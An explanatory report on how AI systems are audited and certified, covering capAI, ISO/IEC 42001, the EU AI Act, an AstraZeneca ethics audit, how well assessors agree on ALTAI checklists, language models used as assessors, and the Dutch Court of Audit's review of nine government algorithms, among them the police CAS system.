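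Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, turned ethics-based auditing into a procedure for complying with the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. It covers five stages in a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The organisation produces three documents:

1. An internal review protocol, which records how the organisation prevents, detects and corrects failures at each stage. Access is restricted.
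2. A summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems.
3. An external scorecard for customers and others, covering the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

The confidential protocol can matter more than the public scorecard. Like a company's accounts, it may become evidence in a legal dispute, and staff who know this have a reason to answer carefully but also to write down less. *capAI* promises an "independent" assessment, but its protocol is a tool for internal quality assurance, so readers of the scorecard would need to know who filled in the protocol.

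### What an ISO certificate covers

*Certified* is ambiguous in this field. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European standards report, distinguishes between assessing products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for management systems, which here means the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI.

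The standard requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the effects on individuals and society. It must also carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists possible controls for areas such as data quality, suppliers and information for users. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or excluded each control.

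ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on differences between groups. A hospital could hold the certificate while using X-ray software that misses more tumours in women than in men. The certificate would mean that the hospital has a procedure for finding and handling such problems, and that auditors saw evidence of the procedure in use, but it would not show whether this particular system is ethical.

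ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, with requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology. Under the general standard, a certifier may not sell a client advice on building the management system it will certify. The first audit has two stages. The first checks whether the organisation is ready, and the second checks whether it does what its documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

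The certifier cannot issue a certificate until it has verified that the organisation has corrected every major failure. It can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. But the organisation pays the certifier, the auditors check only samples, and the certificate may cover only part of the organisation. A buyer should check that the stated scope includes the team responsible for the product.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

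The AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026 to include that year's amendments.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots |
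| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, and a transparency rule for certain content-generating systems that were already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to manage the system's risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation, build in logging, give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling the system, the provider will have to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a guide to this assessment.

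For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, providers of these systems can use internal control if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. If providers haven't applied them, an outside assessor must take part.

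Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system, as with a self-assessed checklist, but it also signs a declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance. If the system does not comply, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The provider must also monitor the system in use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand. This rule is similar to an expiry condition on a checklist grade.

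The law is weak as a way of judging systems already in operation. Its transitional rules mostly exempt high-risk systems in use before the relevant deadline until someone changes their design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The other weakness is that criteria such as "appropriate" accuracy are inexact. Harmonised standards are supposed to define them more precisely, and a provider that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on providers' quality management, and were still working on the rest. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too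 demanding and argues that the amendments mostly gave Brussels more time.

### Twelve months inside AstraZeneca

Few researchers have watched an ethics audit from inside the company. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes one such audit at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees. The company had published its own principles for data and AI in November 2020 and hired a professional services firm to audit it against them in late 2021. Over 12 months, the researchers sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

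The audit had two parts, a review of how the company governed AI and a closer look at selected projects. In both, the auditors interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents. They did not review source code or datasets, or test any model's outputs. One employee questioned what this had to do with AI.

Several obstacles were organisational. Staff at AstraZeneca disagreed about what counted as AI. The internal audit department feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians objected to extra rules for methods they had used for years. The company settled this with examples. Its rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test.

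The examples were practical but did not produce a full list of the company's AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to suggest projects for closer study. The researchers do not accuse anyone of hiding a bad project, but an audit offers little protection against that when the auditors cannot choose their own sample.

AstraZeneca's divisions also worked independently and understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of patients, while commercial staff tended to think of money and contracts. Even during the audit, some employees had not heard of the document that turned the principles into rules. Suppliers were another difficulty. When the auditors asked about the training data for a system supplied by an outside partner, a participant said AstraZeneca had already tried to get the data but had no access to it.

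The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Separately, about four full-time staff had spent 2020 and 2021 putting the company's AI governance into practice.

At AstraZeneca, Mökander and Floridi saw managers discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures because an audit was coming. They did not measure whether any AI system behaved differently afterwards. They accept that this kind of audit can verify claims about a company's quality management but not about the effects of a self-learning system over time. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the university administered, and the researchers describe their work as independent. The funding is a reason to treat the favourable observations with some caution. It casts less doubt on the obstacles they reported, because a sponsor would have little interest in exaggerating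 them.

### The same points, side by side

The table compares a self-assessed checklist such as ALTAI with three formal procedures. The cost in the last column is a European Commission estimate from 2021, which Mökander and Floridi report along with critics' objections that it is too low.

| | Self-assessed checklist | AstraZeneca's audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI Act, internal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
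| Who sets the criteria? | The list's authors, though users may choose among the questions | The company | The standard, with controls that the organisation selects | EU law, with most standards unfinished |
| Who assesses? | The organisation | A hired firm | A certifier that may not advise the client | The provider |
| What evidence? | Whatever the respondents know or look up | Interviews and sample documents | Records, interviews and observation of routines | Technical documentation, including test results |
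| Does anyone sign and answer for the result? | Usually not | The firm reports to the company | The certifier issues a certificate and can lose its own accreditation | The provider signs and is legally responsible |
| Must anyone act on the findings? | No | Management decides | Yes, to get or keep the certificate | Yes, by law |
| Cost | Staff time | About 2,000 person-hours | Fees and staff time, every year | €16,800–23,000 per system |
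| What happens on failure? | A low score | An unwelcome report | No certificate, or its suspension or withdrawal | No lawful sale, and possible fines |

In the internal audit that Raji and colleagues propose, employees assess the system against the company's own criteria, as in many self-assessments, but they have an insider's access and can advise against launching the product. The company's leaders still make the decision.

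The most obvious argument for checklists is that they cost less than formal audits. A small charity that uses a chatbot cannot spend 2,000 hours on an audit, and Mökander and colleagues warn that the cost of audits may fall hardest on small companies. An assessor can also use a fixed list to ask the same questions about next year's version of a system or about a rival product. AstraZeneca's auditors preferred open questions and follow-ups, which drew out more information, but nobody could repeat the same conversation at another company.

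Checklists are also more open to outsiders. Anyone can read ALTAI, and a journalist or a patients' group can ask a hospital the questions it contains. AstraZeneca's audit was for its own decision-makers, and the study does not name the audit firm because of a confidentiality agreement. Some formal audits are public, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit's reports on government algorithms, but a company that pays for a voluntary audit usually decides who reads it.

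The main objection to checklists is self-grading, as when the developers of AgeX, a dental age estimator, scored their own software. Even honest developers can overlook faults in a system they know well, and an outside auditor can counter that bias. Companies may also be tempted to use a good score as advertising. Mökander and colleagues call this "ethics bluewashing", meaning unsupported claims that make a system look more ethical than it is.

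A defender of checklists can reply that formal audit frameworks contain them too. Raji and colleagues' internal audit framework includes a checklist, ISO/IEC 42001 has a list of controls, and the AI Act has a list of requirements. On this view, the format matters little, and the main differences are in independence, evidence and consequences.

This is largely right, but those three differences do not always occur together. AstraZeneca's auditors were independent but had no technical evidence about the systems. Under internal control, a provider is legally responsible but not independent. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an independent audit, but only of bias. The label "audit" therefore guarantees very little, and a checklist completed by an outsider who has seen the case records could be stronger evidence about a benefits system than a formal audit of the council's policies.

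Checklists and formal audits also differ in who decides what to ask. In the internal audit that Raji and colleagues describe, auditors use the checklist only to confirm that the development documents exist before testing begins, and they base the tests on an analysis of how the particular system could fail. Raji and colleagues also advise against yes/no questions, which encourage box-ticking, and prefer that engineers describe how they assessed a risk.

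Suppose the council's system flags people who have recently moved house, and many of them are women who have left violent partners. A general checklist is unlikely to include a question about this. Even a completely independent reviewer with full access to the records could verify every answer on a fixed list and still miss the problem, unless the list leaves room to investigate problems it doesn't cover.

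## Repeat assessments of one system: do the results agree?

Different people using the same fixed checklist on the same AI system may reach different answers. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent assessors give the same answers. If agreement is low, a grade depends heavily on who assigned it, and an organisation that wants a better grade can look for another assessor. Few researchers have measured agreement for ethics checklists on AI systems in operation. The most direct attempt found little agreement, although assessors tend to agree much more when they check documents against detailed written criteria.

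### Four assessments of one recommender

Tokas and colleagues collected four separate ALTAI assessments of the bought-in recommender in live use at the Norwegian second-hand marketplace. It suggests items based on users' browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics. The three researchers, whose expertise between them covers human–computer interaction, AI and data protection, each did one assessment. Two of the company's employees, one in senior management and one in a senior technical role, did the fourth together.

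The researchers took some care to make the assessments comparable. They traced a buyer's path through the platform and limited the assessment to the recommender, leaving out other AI features such as search. The three analysts then tried out ALTAI's first requirement, human agency and oversight. Each answered the questions alone and noted anything unclear, and they discussed the notes before starting on the full list.

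The results still varied widely. The figures below are approximate, because the paper shows the scores in a chart and describes them in words.

| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1–1.5 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Low to middling | 3 | 3.5–4 | 1–1.5 |
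| Accountability | Low to middling | 3 | 3 | 1–1.5 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Low to middling | 1.5 | Low | 1–1.5 |

If a buyer had required a transparency score of at least 2, the recommender would have failed on Analyst 1's assessment and passed on all the others. The company gave its own system the highest transparency score, but self-flattery doesn't explain the spread, because the company also scored the system at only about 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, generally lower than Analyst 2 did.

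The authors call the low marks for robustness a partial point of agreement, but the marks may reflect the assessors' lack of information more than the recommender's robustness. The analysts had no security test results, performance evaluations or analyses of bias, and the company's staff also had gaps in their knowledge. ALTAI's web tool has no "don't know" option, so the analysts had to guess. The authors did not ask the vendor for its internal documents because they wanted to see how ALTAI works with the information a typical deployer has.

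Tokas and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in expertise, interpretation and assumptions, as well as the missing documents. They accept that their study cannot separate these causes. They recommend using ALTAI's charts to start a discussion about where assessors disagree or lack information, and advise against reading them as objective measurements. The analysts found the process useful for starting such a discussion.

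The company was less impressed. It considered the method thorough but called the analysis "Very little useful" for evaluating the recommender, because the questions seemed to be for firms that develop their own algorithms. The tool's recommendations were also generic, and included a "stop button", which makes more sense for an autonomous machine than for an online shop. The tool did not show which answers had led to which recommendation, so the company could not easily tell which ones mattered most.

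With only four assessments of one system, a single unusual assessor can make a large difference. Without Analyst 1, the transparency marks would range only from 3 to 4, but the fairness marks would still range from below 1 to 3, and the societal well-being marks from about 1 to nearly 4. The study is good evidence that ALTAI scores can differ widely when information is scarce, but it can't show how often they do or whether full documentation would bring them closer together.

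### Several checklists, one system

Changing the checklist also changes the result. Qiang, Rhim and Moon (2023), in *No such thing as one‑size‑fits‑all in AI ethics frameworks*, applied four frameworks to software that helps doctors choose treatments for patients with depression. The client, a Canadian startup with about 25 employees, still had the product in clinical trials, so the study shows how the frameworks work shortly before launch rather than in routine use.

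| Framework | Time | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit, a step-by-step guide from a non-profit think tank | 20 hours | Profiles of the people involved, conflicts between their values, and a plan for handling them |
| The EU expert group's 2019 question list, the forerunner of ALTAI | 9 hours | Mostly yes/no answers about risks the company had assessed and safeguards it had adopted |
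| Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit, a worksheet from San Francisco | 4 hours | Risk levels in six areas, such as accountability and historic bias |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | 90 minutes | Scores, an impact level and the legal requirements for that level |

For the two checklists, from the EU and Canada, the researchers mainly consulted the software team and company policies. The checklists produced definite answers but left little room to ask how or why. One EU question was whether the company had ensured that the system's social impacts were well understood, and the researchers thought answering only yes would miss the point of an ethics assessment. For the two guided processes, they consulted people inside and outside the company and found conflicts between values that a list of safeguards would not reveal. However, the results of these processes were harder to measure or repeat.

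Two senior members of the startup reviewed the reports. They preferred checklists for interim checks, because a specific question is easier to repeat and the answer shows whether anything has changed. They thought the longer processes were more useful early on, for discussions to identify problems that checklists could then track. One of them asked whether people with different training would answer the same questionnaire the same way.

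The study cannot show whether repeat assessments agree, because one researcher applied all four frameworks, with guidance from a colleague. The paper reports a moderate agreement score of 0.545, but this measures how well two authors agreed on which published frameworks met their selection criteria, not on the ethical scores. Qiang and colleagues also interviewed healthy adults instead of patients with depression, so even the longest assessment may have missed concerns that patients would raise.

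In *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025) compared tools from the developers' perspective. They began with 213 AI ethics tools and dropped those that were too technical, covered too few principles or did not suit a finished language model. They chose four of the eight that remained: ALTAI, Model Cards, FactSheets and Microsoft's Harms Modeling. Model Cards and FactSheets are templates for documenting a system. In Harms Modeling, developers rate possible harms by severity, scale, probability and frequency.

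Three developers of a Portuguese-language model tried all four tools. On average, they rated Harms Modeling 4.67 out of 5, Model Cards 4.33, FactSheets 3.67 and ALTAI 2. They found some of ALTAI's questions hard to understand even with its glossary. When the researchers asked which tool had helped most in identifying ethical issues, each developer named a different one. Two of the three thought none of the tools had covered the risk of people using the model for fraud. The developers belonged to the researchers' own group, which the researchers acknowledge as a source of bias.

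The researchers then used only Model Cards and Harms Modeling with the developers of four other models. Each team answered the questions together and tried to agree on a final answer. Afterwards, ten developers individually filled in a form on whether their model had each of 24 risks, such as toxic language or leaks of private information. Within the four teams, developers disagreed about 10, 2, 8 and 18 of the 24 risks, a total of 38 out of 96.

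The team with only two disagreements consisted of two developers, who both said their model had none of the other 22 risks. They may have been right, but two people with the same blind spot would also give matching answers. High agreement therefore does not show that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

When a group produces a single assessment, disagreement among its members can also be hidden. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) reports one such assessment, of a prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Two authors drafted the ALTAI answers, two more helped them refine the draft, and four from industry then reviewed it. This process probably caught mistakes, but the final version doesn't show how much the eight would have differed if they had worked alone.

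### How to calculate agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two assessors give the same answer. It can be misleading because some answers will match by chance. For example, two assessors might each answer yes to 90 of 100 yes/no questions about a council's benefits-screening system. If they had chosen their answers at random in those proportions, both would say yes to about 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9) and no to about one (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on about 82% of the questions.

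Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two assessors, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table compares the two reviewers with another pair, who also agree on 88 of 100 questions but say yes to only half of them.

| | Mostly yes | Half yes, half no |
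|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 84 | 44 |
| Both say no | 4 | 44 |
| They disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In the first column, 16 questions got a no from at least one reviewer, but only four got a no from both. The council needs to know where the problems are, and the reviewers mostly disagree about that, though they agree that most things are fine.

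The same pattern appeared in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where language models judged whether research plans were free of ethical issues. They agreed more than 90% of the time, but kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were acceptable. An ethics checklist for a reasonably well-run system will often have mostly good answers too, so studies of such checklists should publish the raw counts as well as kappa.

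When answers are on a scale, a weighted kappa treats a difference of one point as less serious than a difference of three. The choice of weights matters, especially with few items. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven proposed ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They matched on five and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with one common weighting and 0.74 with another, and changing one rating could move the last figure by about 0.13. ALTAI also produces just seven scores per assessment, so a kappa calculated from two ALTAI charts would be similarly sensitive to the choice of weights and to single ratings.

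Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, also corrects for chance and works with more than two assessors. Researchers don't always interpret such figures the same way. By one popular convention, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial", but Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, considered an alpha of 0.651 too low for strong conclusions.

### Agreement under written criteria

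Assessors agree more often when they apply precise criteria to the same documents. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 85.2%, with a kappa of 0.67, then discussed the rest and settled on joint scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each indicator a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. Its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 items. The indicators and companies had also changed since 2023, so better wording may not be the reason agreement rose.

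Two other projects got similar results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research rated how well published reports covered social impacts. Of 390 pairs of ratings, 85.4% matched exactly and 96.2% were within one point, with alphas of 0.75 and 0.83 for the two kinds of report. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two coders scored 11 AI benchmarks on eight dimensions, using fixed rules that included a protocol for quoting evidence. They agreed on 81 of 88 scores (kappa 0.85).

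These figures are much better than the Norwegian results, but the tasks were easier. The assessors only had to read documents, and they answered narrower questions, such as whether a company has published its energy use rather than whether a recommender is good for society. None of these studies shows that two people would agree as closely about the behaviour of a live system.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method that scores each of a system's safeguards from 0 to 3 under written rules, based on the system's own files, such as configuration settings and security scans. Two assessors scored the same fixed versions of the software. They gave identical scores 60% of the time, and 96.7% of their scores were within one level of each other.

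One-level differences may cancel out in a total, but they add up if one assessor is consistently stricter. In *AIReg-Bench*, six law graduates, law students and lawyers judged how likely AI systems were to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. One tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high. When Marino and colleagues left these two out, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.651 to 0.786. They sensibly kept both in their main analysis, since an unusually strict assessor is not necessarily wrong.

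### Disagreement over facts, meanings and values

Two assessors of the council's system may disagree because they know different facts. One has heard that caseworkers can overrule the system, and the other has seen a log in which they never do. Evidence rules can reduce such disagreement if both assessors work from the same records. Huang and colleagues found that their assessors' disagreements were concentrated where the evidence was a written description with no file to inspect. Training assessors would help less here because it wouldn't give them a missing test result. Official reviewers can also reach different findings, as two reviews of the same 32 New York companies did.

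Assessors with the same facts may still interpret a question differently. In the benchmark study, two coders who had read the same material disagreed about HELM, a set of tests. One gave it credit because its explanation metrics made a model's reasoning more transparent. The other gave it none, and argued that the metrics were for researchers while the criterion was about checks for users. The coders agreed least (kappa 0.577) on a dimension where the boundaries between scores were especially contested.

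The obvious remedy is to reword the questions, preferably with an example for each possible score. Tokas and colleagues recommend examples from the assessor's own field, such as online shopping or medical imaging. Practising together also helps assessors find ambiguous wording, but the Norwegian analysts practised on only one of ALTAI's seven requirements. A better trial run would include at least a few questions from each requirement.

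Disagreement over values is harder to remove. Under the EU list that Qiang and colleagues used, a system should provide explanations that all users can understand. The startup thought this inappropriate for its product, because patients who saw all the recommended treatments might lose trust in their doctor and obtain a different drug illegally. A patients' group might reply that people have a right to know what the software recommended. Both sides could agree on what the software does and what the question means, and still answer it differently.

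Low agreement between raters can have causes other than different values. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated how well AI assistants' replies supported human agency, meaning people's control over their own choices. Individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others, with an alpha of 0.320. Some may have disagreed about how much an assistant should decide for people, but the paper also suggests that the workers had limited knowledge or spent little time on each reply.

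Training can get assessors to apply the same standard, but someone has to choose that standard first. If a council allows its system to wrongly flag disabled claimants at up to 1.25 times the rate for others, two trained assessors should reach the same verdict. People who consider 1.25 too high will still disagree with the council. Publishing the threshold and the objections to it is better than treating the assessors' agreement as proof that the threshold is right.

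An average or median can hide this kind of disagreement. For one credit-scoring system in *AIReg-Bench*, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 for compliance with the AI Act's rules on managing risk. The median is 5, so a reader who saw only that would not know that one expert considered the system very unlikely to comply. When scores are this far apart, a published grade should include each assessor's score and reasons.

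### Language models as assessors

Language models could make repeat assessments much cheaper. The safest way to use them is probably to have them find evidence for people to judge. Wan and colleagues found that using AI agents improved their search for information about companies, but the researchers still reviewed everything the agents found.

Other projects also use models to do the scoring. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated process that searches for a model's documentation, has three language models label each part "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and takes the majority label. This should remove occasional errors, but not errors the models share, such as treating a confident paragraph about fairness as a measured result.

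Marino and colleagues tested ten models on the same 120 documents that their legal experts had judged. The models' agreement with the median expert, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rating was within one point of the median on all but seven documents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. However, a high kappa only means that a model judges documents much as these experts did, and the experts often disagreed with one another.

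Some of the models were also too lenient. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 54.2% of the documents higher than the median expert did and only 1.7% lower. Instructions to be harsh and critical made another model, GPT-4o, less lenient but worse on the other three measures of accuracy. Because real documents are rarely public, a language model wrote all 120, and the systems they describe are fictional. Marino and colleagues warn that real developers could tailor their documents to get a good result from an automated assessor.

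Language models are less reliable when they answer a questionnaire in place of an expert. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answering security surveys were not fully consistent from one run to the next, and their answers had little in common with those of six human experts. The experts' answers also varied widely. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did. An organisation that let such a model fill in its checklist could make its system look safer than its own experts would judge it to be. One precaution is for people to recheck a random sample of the model's answers, including the favourable ones, against the original evidence.

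## Field audits of systems in operation

The stakes are higher when auditors judge software used to award rent benefits, direct police patrols or identify faces in a crowd than when they judge an online shop's recommender. The Netherlands Court of Audit, a researcher at Cambridge and a network of experts called Z-Inspection have all assessed such high-stakes systems against ethical requirements. Their access to evidence differed greatly. The Court can ask a ministry for its records, the Cambridge researcher used only public information, and Z-Inspection's experts work with the organisation that runs the system.

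### The Dutch framework

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit published a framework for judging the algorithms that ministries and agencies use. The Court (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) is the independent body that checks whether the government spends public money and carries out policy properly. Nearly every ministry was working on its own guidelines for algorithms at the time, but the government had no shared set of basic requirements. The Court's framework covers four areas:

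- **Governance and accountability:** who is responsible for the algorithm, what it is for, and what the organisation has agreed with suppliers.
- **Model and data:** the quality of the data, possible bias, and whether anyone tests the output.
- **Privacy:** whether the organisation handles personal data lawfully and collects no more than it needs.
- **IT controls:** who can open or change the software, and whether there are backups.

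Auditors consider ethics in all four areas. The Court started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability), which closely match those behind ALTAI, and linked each to specific risks. An auditor therefore looks for unfairness when checking the model and data, and for threats to privacy when checking who has a password. Most of the criteria come from rules that auditors already knew, including the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and international standards for IT security.

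To test the framework, the Court first tried it on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommended extra checks on citizens' applications, a system that spotted unusual objects for inspectors, and face recognition at the entrance to a building. It did not publish a verdict on each algorithm. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, describes the framework as mainly for auditors, but adds that designers can use it from the start as a source of quality requirements.

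### Nine algorithms, three passes

In 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms in daily use. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report in Dutch, explains how the auditors chose them. They looked for systems that strongly affect citizens or businesses and for those they thought most likely to have problems, across a mix of policy areas and technologies. Because they chose the nine for their risk, the Court warns against drawing conclusions about the government as a whole. The share that failed, six out of nine, is therefore not the failure rate of Dutch government algorithms in general.

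Seven of the nine algorithms are technically simple, and a computer scientist might not call them AI. They include decision trees that apply the rules in a law and programs that match databases. The two complex ones are an image-recognition system for passport photos and a police system that learns from data to predict crime. The Court included simple algorithms because they can affect people just as badly as complex ones can.

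| What the algorithm does | Met the basic requirements? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Yes | |
| Finds the address for a traffic fine | Yes | |
| Flags welfare payments for local authorities to check | Yes | |
| Assesses applications for rent benefit | No | IT controls |
| Assesses applications for a state pension | No | IT controls |
| Assesses applications for COVID-19 business support | No | IT controls |
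| Judges the quality of passport photos | No | The agency could not check the supplier's software, and had not assessed the effects on data protection |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | No check for bias, no data protection impact assessment, unnecessary data |

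The auditors answered all the framework's questions about each algorithm, gave scores, and judged how much risk remained after the organisation's safeguards. The report shows the results for 12 key elements, including monitoring, bias in the data and control of access. An algorithm with a high remaining risk on any key element did not fully meet the framework.

The rule is easy to defend, but it gives very different problems the same verdict. The pension agency could not show that only authorized staff could access the data or change the algorithm. This weakness could let someone without authority damage the data or alter decisions, but it doesn't mean that anyone received the wrong pension. The passport agency's problem was more basic. It had handed the development and management of its algorithm to a supplier under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm, so it could not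 check whether the software still worked properly. If the software had begun to reject more photos of people with dark skin, the agency might have learned of it only from complaints.

The migration department had also outsourced the development and management of its algorithm. Only these two of the nine organisations had done so, and both failed on several counts. Like the Norwegian marketplace in the ALTAI study, they relied on software they could not fully account for, but in their case the consequences could include a rejected passport photo or a mistaken identity.

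The Algemene Rekenkamer reports that most of the organisations did not check whether their algorithm gave systematically wrong results for some groups. The auditors therefore couldn't rule out discrimination, but they did not measure it either. The police algorithm failed on bias because nobody had checked it properly, which newspaper readers could mistake for a finding that it treated some groups unfairly.

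The auditors also found some mundane gaps. Several organisations processed huge numbers of cases and relied on error messages to detect failures. If no message appeared, they assumed that the algorithm had worked. But a program can drop a person's record without producing an error message, and the only way to find out is to compare the program's inputs with its outputs. Organisations did not always do this.

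The COVID-19 support scheme shows how an organisation can use an algorithm carefully and still not know how well it works. The algorithm compared each firm's application with other government data, such as tax returns. It could approve low-risk applications automatically, and those firms received their money within five days, but it could not reject any. If the amount was high or something looked wrong, the algorithm noted what to check and an official reviewed the whole application. The agency used its experience to improve later versions, but it never analysed the differences between what firms applied for and what they received. According to the Court, this left it unclear whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications.

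The agency that sends out traffic fines did better. Its algorithm uses a number plate to look up the owner's name and address in the vehicle register, which is run by another agency. The two agencies had a written agreement on service quality, and the fines agency regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The sample had only two complex ones, so this is weak evidence that complex systems do worse, but a database match is clearly easier to check than a prediction about crime.

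The selection also left out some of the most notorious systems, because the Court considered only algorithms still in use. It had originally picked a risk model that the benefits agency had used since 2013 to choose applications for manual checks. The agency stopped using it in July 2020 because it broke data protection rules, and the Dutch privacy regulator found its use of nationality discriminatory. An audit of systems in operation will tend to miss those that a scandal or a regulator has already forced an organisation to stop using. The Court concluded instead that switching off an algorithm also has drawbacks, because the agency then needed more staff to check applications.

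### What happened to the six

The state secretary for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament before the summer recess. The police and the migration department were less cooperative. The Netherlands Court of Audit called their response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. For five of the six algorithms, the page on the audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) has no follow-up beyond the state secretary's promise, so a citizen can't learn from it whether the pension agency fixed its access controls.

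The sixth, the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), is better documented. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, explains how it worked. CAS divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. It counted recent crimes of a given type in or near each square and known suspects living nearby. A statistical model then estimated the chance of another such crime soon, and a map showed the team which squares were at higher risk and when.

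The government disputed part of the audit result, arguing that the Court had judged CAS against the GDPR even though a separate law covers police data, and that this law did not require a data protection impact assessment for CAS. If so, the police failed the impact assessment item under a rule that didn't apply to them. The objection does not affect the finding that the police had not checked properly for bias.

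In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the justice minister stressed that CAS relied mainly on crimes reported by citizens. The minister argued that the police could not easily reinforce their own prejudices because they did not decide what people reported. Relying on citizens' reports was meant to avoid a feedback loop described in later answers from the Tweede Kamer. If officers patrol an area more, they see more crime there, and if they enter what they see into the system, it sends them back. By then, the police were investigating whether some of their own observations had got into the data.

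The defence was incomplete even if the crime reports were unbiased, because CAS also counted known suspects, and police work helps determine who becomes one. A proper test for bias could have helped show whether this distorted the predictions much.

The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. The fullest explanation is in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026), a parliamentary exchange between an opposition MP and the justice minister. Van Weel, the minister, said the police had started a broader overhaul of their AI governance about a year and a half earlier, including continuous legal, technical and ethical checks. They found that the criteria for CAS no longer met current standards, and that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. Van Weel also conceded that the system's exact operational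 value had been unclear.

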